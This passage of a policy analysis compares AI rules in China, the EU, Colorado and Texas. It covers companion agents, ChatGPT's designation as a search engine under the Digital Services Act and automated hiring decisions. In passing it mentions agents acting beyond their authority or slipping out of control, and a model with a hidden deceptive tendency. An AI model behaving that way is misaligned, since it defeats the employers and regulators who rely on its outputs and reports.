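Commentators have inferred two motives for Doubao and Qwen withdrawing their agent features. Analysts quoted in Yicai's *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (2026) thought that user-made agents on a general assistant were too numerous and varied to review properly. Wallstreetcn's *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026) adds that casual chat with invented characters uses a lot of computing power and earns little. Qwen had opened its platform to outside businesses in June, and companies such as KFC and Luckin Coffee were testing services on it. The two explanations are compatible,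 because a company has less reason to make a feature comply if the feature loses money.

The episode is good evidence that an application rule can affect a general product. The measures concern one use of a chatbot, and within about three months of their publication the companies behind two of China's best-known assistants had announced changes. The companies seem to have expected that some of what people did with their assistants would fall within the definition, and they acted before the rule was in force. Their expectation runs contrary to the objection that general models will escape the definitions in rules on uses.

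The companies also removed much more than the measures required. User-made tutors and task assistants would normally come under the exclusions, but they disappeared along with the virtual girlfriends because they were built with the same feature. To keep the tutors and remove only the companions, the companies would have had to judge an enormous number of agents by how people used them, and a tutor can turn into a companion without anyone editing its instructions. Yicai notes that the authorities had not yet published detailed standards for the tiered supervision the measures provide for. On the day the measures took effect, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of a state standards institute, was still calling for supporting standards, according to Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). The 2025 labelling rules, by contrast, took effect together with their technical standard.

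Some users, who had become attached to their agents over a long time, complained that the companies had applied one blunt solution to everyone. They suggested paid access or identity checks instead. The measures require providers to identify children, so a version with age checks might have been lawful. The tutors were therefore lost partly because the boundary was vague and partly because the companies chose the cheapest way to avoid crossing it.

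ByteDance's notice directed users to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app where they could create new agents, and Yicai found that people could still build humanlike agents on Coze, the company's development platform. In effect, ByteDance moved one function of its general assistant back into a dedicated product. This helps enforcement because a companionship app can check every user's age and show them all the two-hour reminder without interrupting people who are working on a spreadsheet. Yicai reports that some users thought the change moved the problem elsewhere without fixing it.

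Closing a menu of agents also leaves the model able to act as a friend. If a person opens the ordinary assistant every night for comfort, the conversation may become the kind of continuous emotional interaction that the measures describe. Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users by October 2026, according to Xinhua's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026), so even if only a tiny proportion used it this way, that would be a large number of people.

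The national campaign against misuse of AI had also targeted agents before the measures took effect. On 26 June Shanghai's internet regulator announced that it had overseen the removal of more than 14,000 agents. The developer MiniMax took down some that undressed people in photographs or promoted gambling. These removals are little evidence of how well the authorities can detect emotional dependence, which the new measures were meant to address.

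### The May 2026 policy on agents

The Chinese word for "agent", 智能体, is also used for chatbot characters. More broadly, an agent usually means a system that plans a series of steps, uses software tools and completes a task with little supervision. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents in this broader sense.

Secondary sources describe the legal status of the document on AI agents differently. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it "implementation guidelines". The lawyer Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups it with the measures on AI companions as part of a shift towards more detailed rules, which could suggest that companies have new legal duties concerning agents.

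The official text of the agent policy, which Sinocism provides in Chinese and English, supports reading it as guidance. Its title is 实施意见, "implementation opinions", and its stated purpose is to carry out a State Council programme for spreading AI through the economy. The passages on technology and standards mostly set policy tasks, such as supporting research and improving tools, and "encourage" companies to follow the relevant standards. The companion measures, by contrast, are a numbered ministerial order with fines. Under Chinese law a ministry can create penalties only through a formal rule of that kind, so the agent policy cannot by itself expose a company to a fine.

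The policy still matters because it supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and those would bind companies. Mistaking the policy itself for a binding rule is understandable, because an official in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) speaks of "bottom lines and red lines" for agents.

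Existing rules apply to some agents. By October, Beijing's regulator had accepted filings for phone assistants from Xiaomi, Samsung and Doubao. The city was also exploring supervision that would vary with an agent's type and risk.

#### Is an agent an application?

The policy defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out actions autonomously. This definition lists capabilities but does not mention a purpose. An agent might book a train, operate a factory machine or help a court with its files. The University of Hong Kong's data protection office counts 19 priority scenarios in the policy, in sectors from agriculture to banking. However, the policy also calls agents "an important form of artificial intelligence products and services", which makes them sound like another application to add to China's list, next to recommendation and synthetic media.

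Treating agency as a general capability is more accurate, though it belongs to the whole system and not just to the model. A model that is harmless when it only answers questions can become dangerous when a product maker connects it to a bank account and lets it act without asking. A threshold based on training compute would miss this change, because the product maker adds the tools and permissions after training. A rule on listed uses might cover the banking agent but miss one with equally wide powers in an unlisted sector.

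Some risks come from agency itself. The CAC official cites privacy leaks, actions beyond an agent's authority and loss of control over its behaviour. According to AI Safety in China, a report by the technical committee TC260 identifies 11 threats and relates them to agents' perception, planning, memory and action. Its proposals include standards for security testing and for agents that work together. Controls for these risks, such as limits on permissions or a way to interrupt an agent, make sense whether the agent is buying groceries or managing invoices.

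China has begun to write such standards. Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (2026) describes a national series on how agents connect. The series includes identity codes and credentials that let agents check each other's identity. An investigator could use the same credentials to trace an action back to a supplier.

However, a general rule for everything called an agent could easily cover too much. The State Council wants more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and new-generation smart devices by 2027. If China comes close to that target, "agent" will describe a large part of ordinary software, and a rule that imposed heavy duties on anything with that label would apply even to calendar assistants. Duties based on what a system has permission to do, with stricter ones in sectors such as healthcare, would fit the risks better.

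### The debate over one national AI law

The growing number of separate measures has strengthened the case for a law that ties them together. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and at the China University of Political Science and Law have each drafted such a law, both around 30 pages long. A group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "AI Basic Law" on 9 April 2026, the day before the CAC issued the companion measures.

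The Nanjing draft is short by design. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued for a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The basic law would state common principles and leave the details to ministries, so the CAC could keep writing rules for particular services.

The draft is a proposal by scholars and has no legal force, but it would add a good deal to current law. It would give rights to people affected by AI and set separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users. Its high-risk category includes some systems because of their use, in employment, education, finance and healthcare, and others because of their capability, namely large-scale dissemination or automated decision-making that may cause systemic risk. If an employer ranks job applicants with its own private model, the generative AI measures do not protect them, but the draft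 might give them a claim.

AI Safety in China reports that two state media articles in April 2026 opposed a comprehensive law, arguing that "conditions are not ripe" and that it would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. This objection is stronger against a 30-page statute with detailed duties than against the Nanjing draft, which leaves those duties to rules that ministries can replace.

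In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University propose a more gradual approach, with targeted rules first and a comprehensive law once the necessary conditions exist. In the meantime, they would move tested requirements, such as algorithm registration and security assessments, from administrative rules into higher-level law. This would allow heavier penalties, because the State Council caps the fines that ministries can create in their own rules, and the companion measures already reach that cap.

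The official position has moved towards legislation. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, announced that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised faster work on laws covering data, computing power and algorithms, and on rules for important applications. A national law would therefore probably sit above the application rules and leave them in place. Companies would still have to work out whether a particular chatbot was a companion. But the law might at least give them common definitions and divide responsibility more clearly between the firm that supplies a model and the firm that builds a companion with it.

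## European rules on recommender systems when a chatbot does the recommending

The European Union regulates recommendation mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on companies that carry, store or help people find content online. Its approach is nearly the opposite of that in China's recommendation provisions, which list techniques. The text reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) defines a recommender system as a "fully or partially automated system used by an online platform" to suggest information to users or decide its order and prominence.

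That definition specifies a function and a kind of service but no technique, so a hand-written sorting rule and a large language model both qualify. "Online platform" covers only services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public at their request, as social networks and marketplaces do. The definition therefore still applies when a platform changes its software, but it is harder to apply when people get their recommendations from something that may not be a platform.

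### What the Act requires

All but small platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must state in plain language the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters.

Online platforms and search engines take on heavier duties once they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the European Commission formally designates them as very large. For each recommender system, the company must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which roughly means using someone's personal data to predict their interests or behaviour.

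The company must also assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, children or mental health, and take proportionate measures to reduce them. The assessment must consider how the design of recommender systems affects those risks. The company must repeat it every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Independent auditors check compliance annually, and regulators can require the company to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover (Verfassungsblog, *Searching for Answers*, 2026).

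### X changes the software behind its feed

In January 2026 Elon Musk's social network X published code for a new version of "For You", its default feed. According to the documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, the feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere on X. A model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post, for instance by liking or replying to it. Each post's final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system and most of its simpler rules.

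X's ranking model may have little in common with the Grok chatbot. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, suggests that X probably uses a specialised model rather than the version of Grok whose code is public. But every duty on recommender systems would still apply if X used the chatbot itself, because X would still be a platform and the chatbot would be ranking its posts.

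Those duties are harder to comply with when a recommender learns what to promote instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers can list hand-written rules, and outsiders can sometimes find them. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the institute, recalls that earlier versions of X's code openly showed a preference for Musk's own posts. In the new version, any such preference would be part of what the model learned during training. Wiedemann thinks the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Nobody can confirm this from the published code, because X has not released the training data or, it appears, the weights that turn predictions into a score.

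X could still truthfully state its main parameters by telling users that the feed favours posts they are likely to engage with, and whether a predicted reply counts more than a predicted like. But the Act also requires the statement to explain why users see certain information, and "a model predicted that you would reply to this" explains little. A platform could follow the wording of this duty and still tell its users less than it did before.

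A platform can still offer the option without profiling after the change, although it probably needs a separate system to do so. An older ranking formula could drop its personal factors and keep the others, such as a post's age. The Grok-based model relies on each user's history of likes and replies, so it has little to rank by without that history. X's users can switch to a "Following" feed of posts from accounts they have chosen. If that feed lists posts in date order, it needs no predictions about the user, and a new model behind "For You" does not affect it.

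The duty to assess risks adapts best, because it concerns a system's effects. On 26 January, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a wider investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that the investigation now covers X's announced switch to a Grok-based system. Officials can therefore ask whether X examined the consequences of the switch without first having to classify the new system. The Commission opened a separate investigation into images made with Grok. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) still treated that investigation as a test in progress in December.

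The same duty applies to ordinary feeds such as TikTok's. In November 2026, the European Commission provisionally found in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok had neither adequately assessed the risk of "rabbit holes" nor done enough to reduce it. A rabbit hole forms when, for example, someone watches a few videos about sadness or body image and the feed keeps supplying similar ones. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sees implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. Regulators can look for rabbit holes by examining what users are shown, whichever model chose the videos.

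Enforcement is slow, though. Investigations usually take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog, and the Commission had been examining X's recommender systems for two years when it widened the case. A platform could replace its ranking model several times in that period.

### When the recommendation comes from a chatbot

When someone asks ChatGPT which newspaper to read or which pushchair to buy, it does much the same job as a recommender system, but the Act's duties depend on what kind of service ChatGPT is.

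The category "online platform" fits a chatbot poorly because a platform passes on information that its users have provided, whereas the model writes its own answer and shows it to one person. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) discusses a similar objection from the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who argue that users request text from a model rather than provide it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers are not hosted content. They find a better case for the platform category in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish for others to find. A searchable public directory of custom GPTs resembles an app store. On that reading, the software that orders the directory could be a recommender system, but the advice about pushchairs in an ordinary chat still would not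 come from one.

"Online search engine" fits better. The Digital Services Act defines it as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT with web search does this, even though it writes a summary where an older search engine would list links. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act describes such a chatbot when it discusses search engines.

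The case for treating ChatGPT as a search engine is weaker when the model answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the service still meets the same need, and that models store facts in a way that works rather like an index. But the Act's definition requires a search of websites, and it is not clear that a model performs one when it consults no websites, even if much of its training text came from the web. The Act also counts a search engine's users by whether they have seen "information indexed and presented" on its interface. ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, so two people could ask the same question and only one of them get an answer from a search engine. For that reason, Lorente and Gardhouse would count all of ChatGPT's users.

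Some assistants may be neither platforms nor search engines. For example, a shop that sells only its own goods could offer a chatbot that recommends items from its stock. The chatbot would search one catalogue and host nothing for the public. If a marketplace with outside sellers used the same chatbot, the chatbot would be a recommender system, because the marketplace is a platform.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

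OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* gives 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, more than three and a half times the threshold for designation as a very large online search engine. The Commission had hoped to decide on ChatGPT's status in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced the designation on 31 August, making ChatGPT the first AI chatbot with that status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

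In its full press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission reasons that ChatGPT responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and is "hence" a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine. This brief reasoning leaves room for disagreement about the rest of the product. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision does not appear to separate the two, and suggest that the chat function might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. This is plausible because both functions appear in one conversation and the Commission expressly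 mentions its power to examine related systems.

The search-engine label affects which recommender duties apply. OpenAI does not have to publish main parameters under the Act, because that duty applies only to platforms. The duty to offer an option without profiling also mentions search engines, but the Act defines a recommender system as something a platform uses. A literal reading of that definition would leave the mention of search engines with almost no effect, so a court would probably look for another reading.

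For ChatGPT, an option without profiling might mean a search that ignores earlier conversations. A harder case is a parent who mentions twins and a small flat, then asks for a pushchair recommendation in the same conversation. She expects the assistant to use those details, but using them to infer her preferences looks much like profiling.

| Duty | X's feed with a Grok-based model | ChatGPT using web search | ChatGPT answering from training alone |
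|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the main parameters | Applies, but harder to do usefully | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Offer an option without profiling | Applies; probably needs a separate feed | Probably applies from January 2027 | Unclear |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Applies, including before a major change | Applies from January 2027 | Depends on whether chat is a "related system" |
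| Explain algorithms to regulators | Applies; test results matter more than code | Applies from January 2027 | Depends on the same point |

The risk assessment could cover much of what matters in a recommendation. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect it to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, including the effect on publishers. Researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request data from OpenAI. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already making such a request to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that it would sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe. It will have to include its advertising system in the assessment and keep a public archive of the adverts, which should help people find out whether a pushchair company paid to appear.

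### Drafting by function and by type of service

The drafters defined a recommender system by what it does, so X could replace almost all of its ranking software without raising any doubt about whether the definition applied. ChatGPT was harder to classify because the definition also included the words "used by an online platform", which did not clearly cover an assistant, even when people asked it for the same recommendations they had been getting from a feed.

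The Commission solved part of the problem by designating ChatGPT under the Act's definition of a search engine, which covers results "in any format" and not only lists of links. The designation came about ten months after OpenAI disclosed 120.4 million users, and the law allows another four months before the heavier duties apply. The Commission had treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general rules for search engines since 2024, but those rules do not include the systemic risk assessment.

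A legislator could instead define a recommender system by its function alone and reserve the heavier duties for services with a very large number of users. X's feed, a marketplace's shopping assistant and ChatGPT would then come under the same definition. The disadvantage is that the definition would also cover a library catalogue that suggests books and a bank's help page that suggests articles. Limiting the definition to platforms excludes most such systems, so a drafter who removed that limit would need another way to exclude them. The threshold of 45 million users would work for risk assessments and audits, but not for a disclosure duty that also applies to smaller services.

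### An assistant answers one user at a time

There is a reasonable case against extending platform duties to assistants. Much of the concern about platforms is that their algorithms amplify posts by showing them to more and more people. Lorente and Gardhouse, who favour regulating ChatGPT under the Act, acknowledge that it produces each answer afresh for one user and has no followers or reposts. A platform can remove an illegal post for everyone, but an assistant has no single post to remove. Stating the main parameters also makes more sense for a feed, which applies the same few criteria to everyone, than for an assistant, whose criteria change with the question and often come from the user. The costs are also considerable, with Verfassungsblog citing estimates of up to €260 million a year for a large platform.

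This is a good argument against copying every platform duty, but a weaker one against requiring risk assessment, because conventional search engines also answer one person at a time and the Act has always covered them. A model that tends to favour certain shops or newspapers can do so in millions of private conversations. The effect can be large without anyone reposting anything, and it may be harder to notice than a popular post. Lorente and Gardhouse add that a single confident answer gives people less reason to compare sources than a page of links does.

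Private answers make supervision harder. The Act lets researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, collect publicly accessible data from very large services. That could include many posts on a social network, but it excludes nearly every ChatGPT conversation. Researchers without special access would mostly have to ask ChatGPT their own questions and record what it recommends.

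## Colorado and Texas: rules on AI used in important decisions

When an employer uses AI to reject a job applicant, she can't ignore the decision the way she could ignore a bad recommendation from a feed or a chatbot. Colorado passed a broad law on such decisions in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. Texas considered a similar bill in 2025 but enacted a quite different law.

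### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected whether a person got any of the following, or on what terms: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome.

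This is an application rule, and its trigger works well for a model that does many jobs. A general assistant became high-risk when an employer used it to choose between applicants, but the Act's high-risk duties did not apply when the same employer used it to write a newsletter.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact. Developers also had to give deployers documents describing the training data, the system's known limitations, how they had tested it for discrimination and how a person should monitor it. A deployer needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, and had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial modification. It had to tell people before using AI in a decision about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give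 its reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

### Postponement, a lawsuit and a new law

These duties were to begin on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis called a special session, mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget, and asked legislators to take up the AI law as well (The Colorado Sun, 2025). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) began as a replacement for the Act, but legislators could not agree on the substance, and the final bill only moved the start date to 30 June 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* explains. Cost was part of the problem, and Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* cites the state budget director's estimate that the law would cost the state $2.5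 million to $5 million a year.

Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the Act in federal court. The Act never applied to anyone, but accounts differ on what stopped enforcement. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April 2026, while the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cites the attorney general's confirmation that he would not enforce the Act that summer.

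On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repeals the 2024 provisions and replaces them from 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new design to the report of a bipartisan committee set up amid worries about overregulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

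According to the privacy group EPIC, the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The remaining provisions are mostly rights for individuals, who must receive a notice and, after an adverse decision, an explanation, a way to correct their data and a chance of human review.

The new law is broader than the old one in some respects. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", which covers almost any computation on personal data that helps someone make a decision about an individual, so it doesn't matter whether a scoring formula counts as AI. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) adds that the legislature dropped exemptions that had protected some federally regulated firms. The list of covered fields no longer includes legal services but otherwise changed little.

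The test for which systems are covered also changed. A system must now "materially influence" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Under the 2024 Act, a system was covered if its output could have changed the outcome. The new test is fairer to firms that look at a score but ignore it. However, it is harder to apply in advance, which deployers must do because they have to give notice before using the system. The attorney general may therefore write presumptions and examples into rules.

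He published draft rules on 6 October. Writing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft's presumption of material influence went beyond the statute. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

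### Would the rules cover a job advertisement?

Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025, had the same basic design as Colorado's 2024 Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that the bill would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to services and opportunities. They count at least a dozen states with proposals based on the same framework.

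Their main objection is to the bill's definition of "decision", which covered anything that could materially affect access to an opportunity. That would include the small choices that lead up to a final one. When an employer advertises a job on social media, the platform's algorithm determines who sees it. An employer who drafts the job description with a chatbot may end up with different wording, and so with different applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan think both employers might have needed an impact assessment, unless a sympathetic court found that result absurd. Their first employer is a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted users that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small, but a larger employer would still have had the problem.

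They extend the criticism to similar laws in other states, but the chatbot example is weak under Colorado's 2024 Act. An employer drafting a job advertisement has not yet decided anything about anyone, and the Act's main illustration of a substantial factor was content "concerning a consumer", whereas a job description concerns a job. But if the chatbot adds "five years' experience" to the requirements and the employer then rejects everyone with four, the chatbot has helped determine who gets an interview. Because the Act's illustration was not exhaustive, a cautious lawyer could not have ruled out a duty in that case.

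The exclusions in Colorado's 2024 law would not have helped much. They covered spreadsheets, databases, spell-checkers, and chatbots whose usage policy forbids discriminatory or harmful content, but only if the technology was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A system that met that condition was already outside the law's definition of high-risk.

The 2026 law handles the job advertisement example much better. A chatbot that drafts an advertisement normally processes no personal data about applicants, so it is not automated decision-making technology under the law. The law also covers only decisions "about a consumer" and excludes advertising outright. However, the advertising exclusion means that a platform that showed engineering jobs mostly to men would escape these duties too, and the people who missed the advertisement would have to rely on ordinary discrimination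 law. Still, the example is more a reason to write careful definitions than to reject rules on decisions.

### A small firm ranks its applicants

An architecture firm in Denver with 20 employees might receive 200 applications for one job. The office manager could paste the CVs into a general-purpose AI assistant, ask it to rank them, and invite the top ten applicants to interview.

The 2026 law clearly covers this because the assistant processes personal data, ranking is one of the statute's examples of material influence, and 190 people lose their chance of the job. The law excludes chatbots that give consumers information, but only if nobody intends the chatbot for use in a consequential decision and its usage policy prohibits such use. That exclusion doesn't apply here because the office manager intends the assistant for use in such a decision.

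If she had asked only for summaries, the practice would probably have fallen under an exclusion for tools that summarise or organise information for human review. The exclusion does not apply if the output includes an inference that materially influences the decision. A statement in a summary that a candidate "lacks leadership experience" might well be such an inference. The practice's duties could therefore depend on the wording of a single prompt or reply.

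| Duty | 2024 Act, which never took effect | 2026 law, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants about the AI before the decision | The practice, directly if possible | The practice; a prominent public notice near the application form is enough |
| Explain a rejection | The practice gives its main reasons and the AI's contribution | The practice describes the decision and the AI's role within 30 days |
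| Offer human review | The practice, if technically feasible | The practice, if commercially reasonable |
| Check for discrimination in advance | The practice and the assistant's developer | Nobody, under this law |
| Document the system's limits | The assistant's developer, on a literal reading | The developer, only if it marketed, configured or contracted the assistant for such decisions |

In 2024 the Colorado General Assembly excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk programme and the impact assessment, provided they used the system for purposes that its developer had disclosed to them. A small firm that bought a dedicated hiring tool would probably have qualified, but one that used a general assistant for hiring might not have, because the assistant's developer may never have mentioned that use. The 2026 law has no exemption for small firms, though it drops the heaviest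 duties for everyone.

A rejected applicant can ask the practice for the name, version and developer of the system and the sources of her personal data. The practice knows most of this, since it chose the assistant and supplied the CVs. But the person who carries out a human review must also be able to understand the system's material limitations and the "principal factors" behind its output, which are much harder to find out for a general assistant. Its public documentation is unlikely to cover how well it ranks architects. The manager could ask the assistant why it placed someone 60th, but its answer, though fluent, may not describe what produced the ranking.

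She also has no right to demand anything better. The developer owes deployers documentation and warnings about material updates only where it marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the system for consequential decisions. If the company behind the assistant changes the model and the rankings shift, it need not tell a customer who was using the assistant for a purpose it never advertised. This limit is fair to the developer, which cannot write instructions for every use a customer might invent, but it leaves the practice with duties that depend on information it may be unable to get. The statute makes some allowance for this by entitling the applicant to details about the system only to the extent that the practice has received them from the developer.

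The practice has two sensible options. A partner could reread the CV of anyone who asks for a review and ignore the ranking, which would probably help the applicant more than any document. Or the practice could buy a hiring tool, whose seller would have to supply the documentation. But that seller may have built the tool on a general model, and the model's developer has no duty if another firm integrated the model into the tool without the developer's "actual knowledge". This gives the developer a reason not to check its own usage logs, from which it could learn a good deal.

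If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. The developer is not liable under this provision for a use it did not intend, document, market, configure or contract for, so the practice, as the deployer, would probably be solely liable.

The software industry group BSA (2024) had proposed treating a system as high-risk only if its "intended purpose" was to make a consequential decision. If the developer's intention settled that question, the rules would have covered neither the general assistant nor the practice. Colorado instead based the deployer's duties on what it does with a system, and the developer's duties largely on what it sells the system for. So when a general assistant replaces hiring software, the 2026 law's duties for deployers still apply, but much of what it requires of developers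 does not.

### Why regulate the decision?

The best argument for such rules is that the harm depends on the setting, which the deployer controls. The same assistant can rank CVs for a student practising job applications and for an employer filling a post, but only the employer's ranking can keep someone from getting a job. The employer writes the prompt, knows what the work involves, and decides whether a person will check the result.

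Rules on decisions also cover software that uses too little computation to meet any compute threshold. A ten-line script that rejects any job applicant with a career gap takes almost no computation, but it can harm parents and people who have been ill as much as a large model can. Colorado's 2026 definition includes such a script. It excludes spreadsheets only if they need human analysis and use no machine learning.

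The 2026 law reflects this argument less strongly than the Act it replaced. An applicant will learn that an assistant ranked her, but she cannot see that it also lowered the rankings of most other parents. Finding such a pattern requires comparing many applicants, and the old Act's impact assessments, whose loss EPIC regrets, would have made someone responsible for doing so.

### Costs, unforeseen uses and hidden faults

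Rules on decisions impose costs on many businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, while a rule like HB 1709 would have applied to a vast number of businesses, many of them unable to answer technical questions that expert researchers find hard. They expect some firms to avoid AI altogether and others to leave every decision about it to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that general technologies bring benefits when many people experiment with them. This is a serious objection to compulsory impact assessments for ordinary employers, but a weaker one to requiring a notice and a second look at a CV. How much weaker is hard to say, because Crenshaw complains that Colorado's officials have published no quantitative estimate of the costs to business, and the 2024 Act never ran long enough to produce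 one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can foresee how people will use general models. Colorado partly avoids this problem by listing fields of decision instead of uses of AI. Employers, landlords and lenders were making these decisions long before chatbots existed, and a new way of using AI to choose tenants would still fall within a listed field. The list does not cover harms that involve no such decision, like emotional dependence on an AI companion or help with a cyberattack.

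A deployer also cannot do much about faults it cannot detect, such as the deceptive tendency in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. Colorado's law does not help the architecture practice with such faults, and no notice to job applicants could. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* makes a related point about effects that no single product causes, using smartphones and teenagers' mental health as an example. Similarly, if thousands of employers use the same assistant, a quirk in it may get the same person rejected everywhere, and each employer's notice will look unremarkable. Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build it, and accepts that this means tolerating some preventable harms in the near future. Those harms would probably include unfair rejections by ordinary employers.

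### Texas and the case for existing law

Texas instead passed a law that mostly regulates conduct. House Bill 149, signed in June 2025 and in effect since January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or to encourage self-harm or crime. Under the law, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. The law does not require private employers to assess their systems or notify applicants. If a Texas firm's assistant marked down people with career gaps and nobody had meant it to, the firm would probably not have broken this law, although other employment law would still apply.

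This is close to what Perault recommends, though his firm, a16z, has a financial interest in lighter rules. He would add new rules only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs. He argues from the history of the internet, where American law left protocols such as TCP/IP alone and regulated the browsers and websites that people used. That history is a good argument against rules on models but a much weaker one against Colorado's approach, since a rule for employers who use AI also regulates the application.

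Existing law is hard to enforce in hiring because an applicant who does not know that a machine ranked her is unlikely to suspect that the ranking was discriminatory, let alone sue. Colorado's notice helps to fill that gap, which shows how an application rule can make a conduct rule easier to enforce. The 2026 law also leaves the state's anti-discrimination statutes in force and makes clear that compliance with the new duties is no defence to a claim under them.

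Colorado has provided little for enforcement, though. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a firm 60 days to correct a violation before he sues, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. According to Crenshaw, the department has indicated it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases he has brought against developers and how many against deployers.

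## The EU AI Act: a law on uses that added rules on models

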